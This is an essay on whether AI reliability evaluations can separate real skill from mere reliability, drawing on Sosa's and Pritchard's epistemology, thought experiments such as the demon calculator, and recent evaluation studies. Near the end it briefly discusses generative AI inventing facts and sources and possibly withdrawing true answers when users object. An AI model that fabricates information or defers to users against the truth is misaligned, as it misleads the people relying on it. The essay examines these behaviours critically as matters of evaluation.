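# Whether AI reliability evaluations can tell skilled systems from merely reliable ones

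## What reliability and skill mean, and why a test can confuse them

A reliability evaluation measures how often an AI system gets the right result under stated conditions. Right answers can come from sources that have little to do with ability, so the usual interpretation of a high score, that the system is good at the task, depends on an extra assumption. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and engineers have each developed some of the terms for distinguishing these cases.

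Two imaginary multiplication machines illustrate the problem. The table machine looks up answers in a stored list of all 9,801 products from 1 × 1 to 99 × 99. The procedure machine stores no products above 9 × 9 and uses long multiplication. For 47 × 36, it works out 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, then adds them to get 1,692. An examiner tests both machines on all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. Both score 100%, however often the examiner repeats the exam. Then the examiner asks for 123 × 45. The procedure machine returns 5,535, but the table machine returns nothing because that product isn't in its list.

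Millière and Rathkopf (2024) draw the same contrast for addition in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They argue that a language model that relied on a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not extend the table to new cases. A network that had learned a general algorithm could count as competent even if no human adds that way.

### Reliable, safe, skilled

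A system is reliable if it is usually right. In philosophy, this idea comes mainly from Alvin Goldman, who proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified when the process behind it produces mostly true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman left vague what share of the beliefs must be true, but it should be well above half and need not reach 100%.

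A success rate depends on which cases are counted, though, and philosophers have never agreed on how to choose them. They call this the generality problem. Suppose Smith looks out of the window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The process behind this belief could be described as "vision" or as "seeing a maple on a sunny afternoon", and each description has its own success rate. The table machine raises the same problem. It is right every time on factors up to 99, but on factors up to 999 it holds only 9,801 of 998,001 products, just under 1%. Both figures are correct, so calling the machine reliable means little without stating the range of factors.

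Goldman replies with the example of Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her shots at the local gym. A friend who watches her can rightly conclude that she uses some fairly reliable process, even if the friend can't describe it. This makes reliability comparatively easy to measure, but it also means that a reliability score carries little information about the process.

Philosophers call an answer safe if it could not easily have been wrong. The standard formula is that if someone were to believe the claim, it would be true. Any correct arithmetic answer meets this condition trivially, because 47 × 36 is 1,692 whatever happens. For arithmetic, it is more useful to ask whether the method that produced the answer could easily have produced a wrong one. Reliability does not guarantee safety, since a system that is right 99 times in 100 may be right on a given question only because of lucky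 wording. The table machine's two-digit answers are both reliable and safe as long as nothing disturbs the table.

A system is skilled if it is right through its own ability, meaning a stable capacity to succeed across a range of cases by responding to what makes an answer right. The table machine is safe without having the skill of multiplying, and the archer example below will show skill without safety. Reliability, safety and skill therefore don't form a ladder in which each rung includes those below.

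Engineers use "safety" differently from philosophers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide the reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) into consistency across runs, robustness to disturbances, predictability of failure, and safety, by which they mean that failures do limited harm. To calculate an agent's safety score, they multiply the share of tasks in which it breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, on a scale up to 1, and subtract the result from 1. An agent that breaks a rule in one task out of ten, with average severity 0.5, scores 0.95. An agent that fails every task without breaking any rule scores a perfect 1. Conversely, a controller that could hardly go wrong might still cause a disaster if it did. This report therefore uses *safety condition* for the philosophers' requirement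 and *operational safety* for the engineers'.

Rabanser and colleagues also treat all four dimensions as independent of raw capability. The table machine is an example of their point that a less capable system can be highly reliable "within its envelope".

### Sosa's archer

The philosopher Ernest Sosa gives the most developed account of success through skill. He judges any performance that has an aim by three standards. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's competence, and apt if it is accurate *because* it is adroit. Sosa's theory of knowledge applies these standards to beliefs, so an apt belief is one that is true because the believer is competent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Virtue Epistemology*).

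A success counts as skilled only if it happened because of the system's ability. Greco, in a review of Sosa's *Epistemic Explanations*, retells a case where this condition fails. A skilled archer shoots well, a gust blows the arrow off course, and another gust blows it back onto the target. The shot is accurate and adroit, but the wind produced the hit. An examiner who counts hits will miss this, and so will one who also checks the archer's form. Evidence that a system has an ability and that it succeeded does not show that the ability produced the success.

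This scheme does not require a mind with intentions. Sosa told Marshall (2016), in *The Virtue Epistemologists*, that aims can be functional, as when a perceptual system represents its surroundings, and the scheme extends even to a heartbeat. So we can ask whether a machine's answer was apt without first deciding whether machines have beliefs.

Suppose the archer shoots well and hits the target, but only a rare combination of weather conditions prevented a gust that would have ruined the shot. The shot is apt, even though it could very easily have missed. Sosa accepts that a person can likewise know something through competence even though they might easily have been wrong. Duncan Pritchard objects with a well-known case in which a driver looks at the one real barn in a county full of convincing fakes and thinks "that's a barn". The driver's eyesight is fine, so the belief looks apt, but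 Pritchard holds that the driver plainly does not know. Some philosophers reply that the belief is not apt, and others that the driver does know, which is also what most non-philosophers say in experiments. Sosa has since added a further grade, secure knowledge, which requires that the competence itself be safely in place. A fighter pilot who often trains in a simulator without realising it, but happens today to be flying a real mission, lacks only that security. Testing does not require settling which of these cases count as knowledge. A system can meet the safety condition or have skill without the other, so a test for one is not a test for the other.

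Sosa also divides competence into three parts. A good driver has the innermost skill, is in proper shape (awake and sober), and is in a suitable situation (a sound road in good weather). A driver in poor shape or an unsuitable situation still has the skill, but will not show it in their driving.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have made a similar point. In his 1965 work on language, Noam Chomsky separated competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, from performance, the behaviour on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives everyday evidence for this distinction. Native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed" or lose track of sentences with several nested clauses because their attention and memory are limited, not because they don't know the grammar. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing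 about gravity, but their poor motor control hides what they know, since they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface.

For machines, Millière and Rathkopf prefer definitions that avoid the word "knowledge". Performance is how closely behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A student may pass by cheating without being competent, or may be competent but fail because of nerves. They complain that researchers who study language models look almost exclusively for good performance without competence.

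There is evidence for this complaint. Hu and Frank tested whether models can distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked which sentence was better English than when the experimenters compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. Answering a question about grammar takes more than tracking grammar. The same model may also fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can write out intermediate steps. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that the format of the input matters. Language models receive text cut into chunks called tokens, and a failure caused by the cutting is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

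This defence can be abused, because someone ingenious enough can blame any failure on circumstances. Firestone gives a counterexample. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, and the shape of their vocal tract might have been the reason. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax, which made it much safer to conclude that the competence was missing. The sensible rule is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. A procedure machine with an eight-digit display fails on 123,456 × 7,891, whose product has nine digits. A wider display would fix that failure but would not help the table machine.

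### Four sources of success that can pass for skill

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) argue that a single accuracy figure on a fixed test does not separate language understanding, memorisation, shortcuts and reasoning. They propose that tests target a whole family of problems governed by one rule, including larger problems and equivalent wordings. They concede that even then a finite test can expose failures, but success is evidence only about the cases tested. Four sources of success should be considered separately, because a change to the test that reveals one may not reveal another.

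The table machine answers questions by looking up stored answers. An examiner who knows which questions the table covers can expose the machine by asking others. For more complex tasks, the table would have to be so large that its size is itself a reason to doubt that a system is using one.

A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the test material but doesn't make it right. Melanie Mitchell's newsletter essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that successfully classified photographs of skin cancers, partly by using the presence of a ruler as an important cue, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Even a carefully designed test can contain shortcuts. Jiang and Zhai's test describes a line of people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asks about the two people at the ends. They point out that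 a single statement can settle the question, because if Amy is at one end and in front of anybody, she is in front of everybody. Making the problem larger defeats the table machine at once, but it doesn't remove this shortcut, which works for a line of a thousand people as well as for a line of four.

A guard is a separate part that checks, corrects or blocks what the main system produces, such as a device that intercepts a calculator's errors before anyone sees them. The worry that correct output may not reflect skill goes back to Aristotle. Sosa quotes his remark that a person may produce something grammatical by chance or "under the supervision of another", and that proficiency requires the result to express the speaker's own knowledge of grammar. If the supervisor is perfect, the listener hears only correct sentences, even when the speaker doesn't know grammar.

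A system with limited options can succeed reliably because it has few ways to fail. A vending machine stocked with one kind of drink never dispenses the wrong one. Sosa gives the example of an archer who shoots only from a foot away and would be superbly reliable with what he calls "an unimpressive competence". Limited options can also put a machine at a disadvantage. Firestone notes that image classifiers often have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people may call an object whatever they like, so a classifier's odd answer may be the closest label available.

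### Why "because of how it was built" settles nothing

An origin in design or training can't rule out skill, because then nothing would be skilled. The table machine does what its maker arranged, but so does the procedure machine, so that can't be what is wrong with the table machine. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) observe in *Just aware enough* that artificial systems generally exist to meet functional demands that somebody specified. People's abilities also come from evolution and training. Evolution gave them their eyes, schools taught them long multiplication, and Sosa traces the standards for ordinary human knowledge to "our evolution-derived humanity".

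It is also not enough for the source of success to lie inside the system. Sosa defines a competence as a disposition with a basis in the agent that would make success at least highly likely in suitably normal conditions. Read literally, with two-digit questions as the normal conditions, the table machine meets this definition, because it has a narrow competence at returning stored products. The difference between the two machines must lie elsewhere, and the best candidates are breadth and the way answers depend on the question. Millière and Rathkopf look to the generality and flexibility of the computation. Another difference is that each entry in the table is right independently of the rest, because whoever filled it in could multiply, whereas the same few steps make all of the procedure machine's answers right.

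Both marks come in degrees, and real systems mix the types. Even long multiplication relies on a memorised table of single-digit products. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which language models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that each cover a narrow pattern of numbers. These rules are more general than a memorised table but less general than a procedure, and whether to call them skill depends on how wide a range of numbers they cover.

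Whether a system is skilled also depends on what we count as part of it. van Duijn and colleagues note that an ability absent from a bare model may appear once software around the model adds memory, tools or checking steps. The same question applies to Aristotle's speaker. The speaker and the supervisor together may well be proficient in grammar, but we can't tell from their faultless sentences whether the speaker alone is proficient.

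## Thought experiments about answers that cannot go wrong

Sam walks past Big Ben at three o'clock, looks up, and concludes that it is three o'clock. He is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths* (Roland and Cogburn, 2011) uses this case to introduce the point, accepted by most philosophers, that a true belief reached by luck is not knowledge. Had Sam walked past at 2:55, he would have formed the same belief and been wrong.

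Philosophers have tried to say exactly how Sam differs from someone who looks at a working clock. Two of their proposals work well for clocks but accept every correct answer in arithmetic, however it was reached. Attempts to repair them lead to the example of a broken calculator that never shows a wrong answer, one of the purest examples of reliability without skill.

### Two conditions for ruling out luck

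The first proposal is called sensitivity, and the second is the safety condition already introduced, that a belief could not easily have been false. Philosophers spell out "easily" in terms of nearby cases, or "close possible worlds", which are ways things could have gone without much being different. For a person S who believes p, the conditions are:

- Sensitivity: if p were false, S would not believe p.
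- Safety: in nearly all nearby cases where S believes p, p is true.

To test sensitivity, we suppose that it is not three o'clock and change as little else as possible. Sam still believes that it is three, because the stopped clock looks the same at 2:55. To test safety, we consider the nearby cases in which Sam looks at the stopped clock and comes to believe that it is three. He is hardly ever right in those cases. Sam therefore fails both conditions, while someone looking at a working clock meets both.

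Both checks keep the way of forming the belief the same, a rule that Roland and Cogburn call the Constancy Principle. Robert Nozick's example of a grandmother shows why. She sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, relatives would tell her he was well to spare her feelings, and she would believe them. That mistake doesn't count against what she knows now, because she would make it by trusting hearsay rather than her own eyes. Much of the dispute below is about what exactly the principle keeps the same.

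Safety has become more popular than sensitivity, partly because sensitivity is too strict. *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* (Pritchard 2012) gives the example of Ernie, who drops a bag of rubbish down a well-maintained chute and believes a few moments later that it is in the basement. Ernie seems to know this. But he would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged, so his belief is not sensitive. His belief is safe as long as bags don't come close to snagging in the chute.

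On Pritchard's view, a method can have a very low error rate and still not be safe. In one thought experiment, Lottie and Luttie each hold a losing ticket in a lottery with odds of a million to one. Lottie concludes from the odds alone that she has lost, while Luttie reads the result in a reliable newspaper. Newspapers probably misprint lottery results more often than one time in a million, so Lottie is less likely to be wrong. Pritchard nevertheless holds that only Luttie knows that she lost. Lottie would have been wrong if a few coloured balls had fallen differently, whereas a misprint would have had to get past several careful people.

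### Why arithmetic passes automatically

Sam goes home and checks whether 131,071 is prime. A neighbour's experiments with plasma have damaged his calculator, which now reports that every number is prime. Sam picked the number at random, and it happens to be prime, so he ends up with a true belief. This looks like the stopped clock again. But if p is "131,071 is prime", both conditions hold:

1. Truths of arithmetic are true in every possible case, so there is no case in which p is false.
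2. Sensitivity could fail only if Sam believed p in a case where p was false. There are no such cases, so the condition holds.
3. Safety could fail only if p were false in some of the nearby cases where Sam believes it. Since p is true in every case, the condition holds.

None of these steps involves the calculator, so whether it works makes no difference. Only about one in twelve numbers of this size is prime, so Sam's calculator is wrong about eleven times in twelve, yet his belief still counts as safe. Roland and Cogburn point out that defenders of safety had criticised sensitivity for this weakness without noticing that their own condition shared it.

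One response is to apply the safety condition only to beliefs that could have been false, as Pritchard did in his early work. Hirvelä (2019), in *Global Safety*, objects that the problem arises because the right answer stays the same across nearby cases, even if it could have been different. He borrows a case from John Greco in which a colour-blind man named Fred looks at a frog and believes that it is green. Because of how the local frogs evolved, every frog he could easily have met is green too. Frogs could have been some other colour, so Fred's belief is not a necessary truth, but it is true in every nearby case even though he can't see green. An examiner who showed Fred only local frogs would record a perfect score, and so would one who tested Sam's calculator only on primes.

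### Judging the method instead of the answer

Timothy Williamson and Pritchard proposed much the same repair, judging the method by everything it could have led the person to believe. In Roland and Cogburn's formulation, a belief is safe only if every proposition q is true in nearly all nearby cases where the same method leads the person to believe q.

Pritchard imagines someone who settles sums by tossing a coin and so comes to believe that 2 + 2 = 4. That belief could not have been false, but the coin could easily have led them to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Sam's calculator fails in the same way, because he could easily have entered 131,072, which is even, and the calculator would have called it prime. The calculator in Pritchard's *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (2012) also fails in this way, because it generates answers at random and happens to show 156 for 12 × 13.

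The repair also catches methods that are wrong but consistent. *Lucky Math* (Šuster, 2017) describes Felicity, who simplifies fractions by crossing out a digit that appears in both the top and the bottom. She turns 16/64 into 1/4, 19/95 into 1/5 and 26/65 into 2/5, all correctly. But the same trick turns 27/75 into 2/5, when the answer is 9/25. Nenad Miščević had suggested that mathematical knowledge instead requires that the person would still have reached the same answer if their thinking had gone slightly differently. Šuster replies that Felicity easily meets this condition despite her bad method, because she is stubborn and always crosses out the digits.

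Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, argues that we have little reason to care whether a belief is safely true, and that we want to be safe from error ourselves. The repaired condition comes closer to that, and also to what an examiner does, since examiners judge a calculator by more than one answer.

### The demon calculator

Now suppose that the calculator is still broken and Sam still doesn't know it, but a benevolent demon makes sure it shows only correct answers. Roland and Cogburn designed this case to meet the repaired safety condition. If Sam enters 131,071, the display shows "prime". If he enters 131,072, the demon steps in and the display shows "not prime". Sam would not have read a wrong answer in any nearby case, whatever number he entered. His belief is safe in the original sense because it is a truth of arithmetic, and safe in the repaired sense because the method never produces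 a false belief.

The demon is an idealized guard, and many real products have a less perfect one. The same problem also arises without a guard. Collin (2018), in *Towards an Account of Epistemic Luck for Necessary Truths*, imagines Gullible Joe, who shakes a toy 8-ball and believes whatever it shows. This ball shows only necessary truths about what things are, such as "water is H2O". It has no false messages to correct, so Joe's method passes the repaired condition too, even though he has no idea where the messages come from.

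Collin's own remedy is to define safety and sensitivity over what is possible for all a person knows. Water could not have been anything other than H2O, but for all a person ignorant of chemistry knows, it might be something else. These possibilities include mistakes about necessary truths, so truths of arithmetic no longer pass automatically. It is less clear that the change would separate the demon calculator from a working one, since Sam has the same information in both cases and so the same things are possible for all he knows.

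A defender of the repaired condition could say that the demon is not part of Sam's method. Sam's method is to read a broken calculator, and broken calculators are usually wrong. Roland and Cogburn reply that Williamson and Pritchard cannot use this defense, because both hold that a method includes facts outside the person's mind, such as whether the clock they are looking at works. If the clock's mechanism is part of the method of reading a clock, the demon seems to be part of Sam's method.

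### Temp and the direction of fit

Pritchard accepts that safety is not enough for knowledge, partly because of the following case. Temp finds out how warm a room is by reading the thermometer on the wall. The thermometer is broken and gives random readings within a certain range, but whenever Temp looks at it, a hidden helper heats or cools the room to match the reading. Temp's beliefs are therefore safe, but Pritchard denies that they are knowledge.

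According to Pritchard, the problem is that the facts change to fit Temp's beliefs, when his beliefs should change to fit the facts. Roland and Cogburn compare this to an archer who hits the target because someone moved it into the arrow's path. Pritchard adds that no version of the safety condition could detect the problem, because such a condition requires only that belief and fact match across a range of cases, regardless of which adjusts to the other.

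So Pritchard added an ability condition. In the wording that Milburn (2015) quotes, a person knows something only if their safe true belief is the product of their relevant cognitive abilities, so that the success is "to a significant degree creditable" to them. Carter, in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, describes ability and the absence of luck as two separate demands, and safety covers only the second. Pritchard has kept some form of this two-part view, and in 2026 he turned to generative AI.

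Roland and Cogburn conclude that this diagnosis explains what is wrong with Temp but does not apply to the demon calculator. Temp's helper can heat a room, but the demon cannot make 131,072 prime, so it has to make the display agree with the arithmetic facts. Sam believes what the display shows, so his belief fits the facts, which is the right direction of fit.

Kelp (2013), in *Knowledge*, tells a version of the story in which the person, called Elmo, reads a broken thermometer while someone next door stands ready to correct the reading to the actual room temperature. The reading is adjusted to match the room, so the direction of fit is right, but Kelp still thinks, plausibly, that Elmo doesn't know the temperature. If so, the wrong direction of fit doesn't fully explain even the thermometer cases. Temp, Elmo and Sam all rely on an instrument that contributes nothing to their being right.

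### Whose ability?

The ability condition might still exclude these cases for some other reason. Pritchard claims that Temp's success has nothing to do with his abilities, but Kelp disagrees. Elmo consulted a thermometer rather than a lamp-post. He would have ignored a thermometer with an "out of order" sign and distrusted a reading of minus twenty. These abilities are modest, but Pritchard relies on equally modest ones in his example of Rosita, who arrives in an unfamiliar city and asks the first passer-by the way to a famous landmark. He says that Rosita gains knowledge, and that she deserves some credit because she asked a person rather than a lamp-post and would have noticed an absurd answer.

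Kelp argues that Rosita and Elmo contribute about equally to their own success, so either both contributions are enough or neither is. Hudson (2014), in *Saving Pritchard's anti-luck virtue epistemology*, agrees that Pritchard's theory should credit Temp with knowledge, and argues that Pritchard needs an extra requirement to keep denying that Temp knows. Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, likewise argues that the ability condition doesn't secure the right direction of fit, though Pritchard added it for that purpose.

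Kelp thinks Sosa's theory does better here. Sosa counts a suitable situation as part of a complete competence, and for someone reading a thermometer, that situation includes a working thermometer. Elmo's thermometer doesn't work properly, so his belief is competent and true but not apt, like the shot that a second gust blew back onto the target. The same reasoning would exclude Sam, whose calculator is broken.

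This is the most promising reply, but it depends on what "works properly" means. The demon calculator also gives right answers, so working properly has to depend on where the success comes from. It has to mean something like giving right answers through the device's own mechanism.

### How narrowly to describe a method

Hirvelä keeps the safety condition but applies it only to what he calls virtuous methods, meaning reliable ways of forming beliefs that draw on the person's own abilities. His example is Paige, who works out 12 × 13 on a calculator that is generating random answers. Using a calculator is generally a virtuous method, and Paige uses hers sensibly. But she could easily have read a wrong answer while using the same method, so her belief is not safe.

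Hirvelä's account gives the right result for a random calculator but not for the demon's. Sam uses his calculator as sensibly as Paige uses hers, and he could not easily have read a wrong answer, so his belief passes. The virtue in the account belongs to the user, who can be sensible even when the device is useless.

Another way to exclude Sam is to describe his method more narrowly, and here the generality problem returns. Three descriptions are all accurate:

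- Sam reads answers off a calculator. This method is almost always right.
- Sam reads answers off a calculator that calls every number prime unless something intervenes. Without the intervention, this method is usually wrong.
- Sam reads answers off a broken calculator that a demon always corrects. This method is never wrong.

Only the second description gives the wanted result, and only if we count cases in which the demon does nothing. Those cases are not nearby, because the demon always acts. If we count them, we should also count cases in which a working calculator burns out, and it would follow that nobody learns anything from a calculator.

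Earl Conee and Richard Feldman asked for a formula that picks out one correct description of the method in every case. Hirvelä doubts that anyone needs such a formula, since a theory of knowledge only has to identify the methods that can yield knowledge. His discussion shows that even this is hard. When Pritchard defends safety against an example about a very reliable clock, he treats the clock's being in working order as part of the method. Hirvelä replies with a case in which Tom takes a thermometer at random from a box and happens to pick the only one that works. If Tom's method is "using this working thermometer", he could not easily have gone wrong, so his belief counts as safe. It plainly should not, because he could easily have picked a broken one.

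A method can also be defined too broadly. Suppose the driver among the fake barns looks at a rock and believes it is a rock. The same eyesight could easily have led to a false belief about a barn, but that is no reason to deny that the driver knows it is a rock. Hirvelä therefore counts only errors about the question the person is trying to answer. He admits he has only rough guidelines for deciding what that question is.

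One of Šuster's examples shows how the verdict can depend on this choice. Al wrongly thinks that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 9. He correctly concludes that 7,227 is divisible by 3, because its digits add up to 18. He would also conclude, wrongly, that 7,224 is not, because its digits add up to 15. Šuster says that Al knows the first fact, since his rule never gives a false "yes". But if we count his false "no" answers as coming from the same method, he doesn't know it under the repaired condition.

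Roland and Cogburn (2024) end *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* with what they call a radical suggestion. Perhaps the fault in such cases is that the person lacks a proper belief, and luck has nothing to do with it. Someone who copies "131,071 is prime" from a display without understanding what a prime is may not really believe that 131,071 is prime. If so, there is no special conflict between safety and necessary truths.

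The suggestion makes everything depend on the user's understanding. This has some appeal in Gullible Joe's case, since he may not understand what his 8-ball shows him. But if Sam had a degree in mathematics, he would certainly believe that 131,071 is prime, and the calculator would be just as broken, with the demon still correcting it. Many people also rely on working calculators for calculations they don't understand.

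### Separating the user's skill from the device's

Sam presses the same keys, reads the same display and has no reason for suspicion whether or not his calculator works. This is the most difficult point for anyone who wants to exclude the demon calculator. Sam would probably have been wrong without the demon, but Roland and Cogburn reply that the user of an ordinary calculator would probably have been wrong without a working circuit. Both users depend on something outside themselves that they have not checked. Roland and Cogburn conclude that Sam knows in both cases or in neither.

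This seems right about Sam. His skill consists of choosing a suitable device, entering the number correctly and noticing absurd results, and it is the same in both cases. But telling primes from other numbers is a different skill, which Sam doesn't use in either case. The circuit does that in the working calculator, and the demon does it when the calculator is broken. So we can't infer from Sam's equal contribution whether the two calculators are equally capable.

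Separating the skills also makes it less obvious that Sam lacks knowledge. Suppose the demon is a mathematician who watches the number Sam enters and sends the correct answer to his display. Sam is then in much the same position as Rosita, who learned her way from someone who knew the city. He is wrong about where his answer came from, and philosophers may disagree about whether that matters, but the calculator can't identify primes in either case.

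In Keith Lehrer's 1990 case of Mr Truetemp, a surgeon implants a tiny, very accurate thermometer in Truetemp's head, along with a computer that causes him to think of the correct temperature. Truetemp doesn't know about the implant. He is slightly puzzled about why he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks his thoughts against a thermometer. When he thinks that it is 104 degrees, he is right. Lehrer held that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, and used the case to argue against the theory that reliability is enough for knowledge.

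*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* (Sankey 2022) argues that Truetemp has a reliable process but not a skill. An archer becomes skilled through practice and instruction, and Truetemp has had neither. He also shows no curiosity about where his thoughts come from, though Sankey attributes this to the surgery. If practice is meant as a general requirement, it rules out too much, because people see colours without taking lessons. Carter has a better explanation. He says that Truetemp's thoughts simply happen to him, and that he exercises no more ability in having them than a man exercises in being struck by lightning when a demon strikes him every 25 December.

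Yet nothing is wrong with the implant. It measures the temperature, and its output changes when the temperature does. Truetemp is an idle user with a capable device, whereas Sam is a sensible user with a useless one:

| Case | What the user contributes | What the device contributes | What secures the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working calculator | Sensible use | A way of identifying primes | The device |
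| Demon calculator | Sensible use | Nothing | The demon |
| Temp | Sensible use | A random reading | The helper, who changes the room |
| Truetemp | Nothing | An accurate measurement | The device |

All four arrangements are reliable, and all are safe in the repaired sense. As with Aristotle's speaker and supervisor, whether they are skilled depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Truetemp with his implant can detect temperatures, and the calculator with its demon can identify primes, but neither the man nor the calculator can do this alone.

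Defining ability more carefully doesn't remove the need for this decision. *In Defence of Virtue Epistemology* (Kelp 2011) discusses Greco's definition, on which someone has an ability, relative to an environment and a set of conditions, if they succeed at a high rate across the close cases where both stay the same. If the demon is part of the environment, the broken calculator succeeds at a high rate, so it has the ability to identify primes. To avoid this result, we have to leave the demon out of the environment, which the definition doesn't require.

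Once the boundary is in place, we can test whether the calculator can identify primes by removing the demon, leaving the calculator as it is and entering 131,072. Removing the demon doesn't change the calculator, whereas burning out a circuit does, so Roland and Cogburn's comparison with a burnt-out circuit is no objection to this test. The test does break the Constancy Principle, since Sam's method of getting answers included the demon. This is why the safety condition can't test the calculator's own ability. It concerns what would happen while the whole arrangement stays in place, and that ability shows only when the calculator is separated from the demon.

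Collin's 8-ball is harder to examine because it has no demon to remove, and shaking it again only produces another true answer. Someone who wanted to know how it gets its answers right would have to open it.

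## Whether reliability is enough for trusting an AI system

People who use an AI system can rarely inspect how it works. At best they know how often it has been right so far and on what kinds of question. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record justifies believing its next answer.

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that reliability is not enough for trusting an AI system. He grants that generative AI, the kind of system behind chatbots and image generators, is usually right, but he denies that anyone should trust it as a source of information. His opponents, the computational reliabilists, hold that a properly established good record is enough justification, even when nobody can follow how the system works.

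### Pritchard's argument

Pritchard distinguishes trusting a person, who betrays you by letting you down, from trusting an object such as a parachute, which can only disappoint you. To deserve the first kind of trust, an informant must believe what they say. Pritchard borrows Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution well without believing any of it. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but they would feel betrayed if they found out. Pritchard thinks generative AI is more like a thermometer than a liar, because it doesn't understand its outputs and so can't believe or disbelieve them.

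That leaves the kind of trust we place in objects. His argument here has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To trust an object is to rely on it for some outcome. For a source of information, the outcome is a true answer.
2. Relying on it is appropriate only if the outcome is safe, meaning that it could not easily fail to occur.
3. A high success rate does not make an outcome safe.
4. Generative AI has a high success rate, but it is indifferent to truth and could easily give a false answer.
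5. So its answers are unsafe, and we should not trust it as a source of information.

Pritchard also holds that knowledge requires safety, so someone who believes something solely on the basis of an AI's answer doesn't know it. He allows that people can gain knowledge with AI's help if they check its answers. He leaves open whether future AI could be trustworthy, though he doubts that agents built on generative AI will be.

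He supports premise 3 mainly with the example of a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. He also uses the lottery ticket example from his earlier work. The two are fragile in different ways. The parachute has a thin margin on each jump, so slightly worse conditions might make it fail much more often, whereas the ticket has no margin and lost only because of how one random draw came out.

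Pritchard adds that parachutists carry a reserve to ensure that failure could not easily occur, not because the main parachute is unreliable. But a reserve also improves reliability. If each parachute fails once in 100 jumps, independently of the other, both fail on the same jump only once in 10,000. The example therefore doesn't show that people care about safety beyond reliability. Still, the reserve provides the safety Pritchard asks for without fixing any flaw in the main parachute, so an AI system with a similar safeguard could be trustworthy in his sense without being skilled.

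### Whether AI's correct answers are nearly wrong

Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Pritchard's evidence is that generative AI invents facts and sources, and usually withdraws them as soon as a user objects. He reasons that a deceiver would insist on the false claim, and that a confused informant would have been trying to get the facts right. He concludes that the system is unconcerned with truth, and calls this "epistemic indifference", a term from Johan Fredrikzon.

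But indifference to truth doesn't make a source unsafe. A thermometer is indifferent to truth, and a good one deserves our trust. The table machine is just as indifferent, and its two-digit products could not easily be wrong. A source's safety depends on how easily it gives false answers, and indifference at most explains why it gives them. The quick retractions are also hard to interpret unless we know how readily the model withdraws true answers when a user wrongly objects. If it does so just as readily, it is deferring to the user, and the retractions tell us little about how it produced its answers.

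*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that accuracy scores can hide a difference that matters here. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, one makes something up and the other declines to answer, so only the first misleads anyone. The paper proposes a purely behavioural measure of how well a model holds back near the limits of its knowledge. If models differ on such a measure, premise 4 may be true of some and false of others.

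Pritchard's other evidence is that tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can make an AI describe it wrongly. He cites only a 2019 study by Su and colleagues, who changed a classifier's answer by altering a single pixel. Their systems chose labels from a list and are much older than those he discusses, and the researchers had to search for the right pixel. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, accepts the safety condition but denies that this kind of weakness violates it. Zoo visitors can know that they are looking at a zebra even though someone could disguise a mule as one, unless such tricks are common where they are.

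Invented facts are better evidence because they occur in ordinary use, without an attacker. How often they occur depends on the task. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports tests of 34 models on 200 questions under six conditions, such as answering with no documents or with clean evidence. The condition explained 43%, 45% and 38% of the variation on three measures, while the model family explained 9%, 8% and 17%. The paper is about operational safety, so it doesn't test premise 4 directly, but its results are a reason to doubt any single verdict on generative AI as a whole.

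An examiner can find out whether a correct answer was nearly wrong only by varying whatever could easily have been different and counting the errors. For a chatbot, this includes the random draws it uses to choose words, the phrasing of the question and irrelevant material earlier in the conversation. Suppose that two models each get 990 of 1,000 questions right. Model A fails the same ten questions on every run, however the examiner phrases them, while Model B fails a different, random 1% each time. The examiner can't tell them apart from a single run, but over 100 runs A's 990 correct answers never change, while B gets each question wrong about once. By the standard Pritchard applies to the lottery ticket, all of B's correct answers are unsafe and A's are safe. A's users still have reason to worry if they could easily have asked one of the ten questions it fails.

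Pritchard reports no measurements of this kind. Researchers have since measured the consistency of current models, and their results bear on premise 4 much more directly than the 2019 images do. A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for these measurements, since in the clinical tests without documents it averaged 94.9 on correct answers and 87.8 on dangerous wrong ones.

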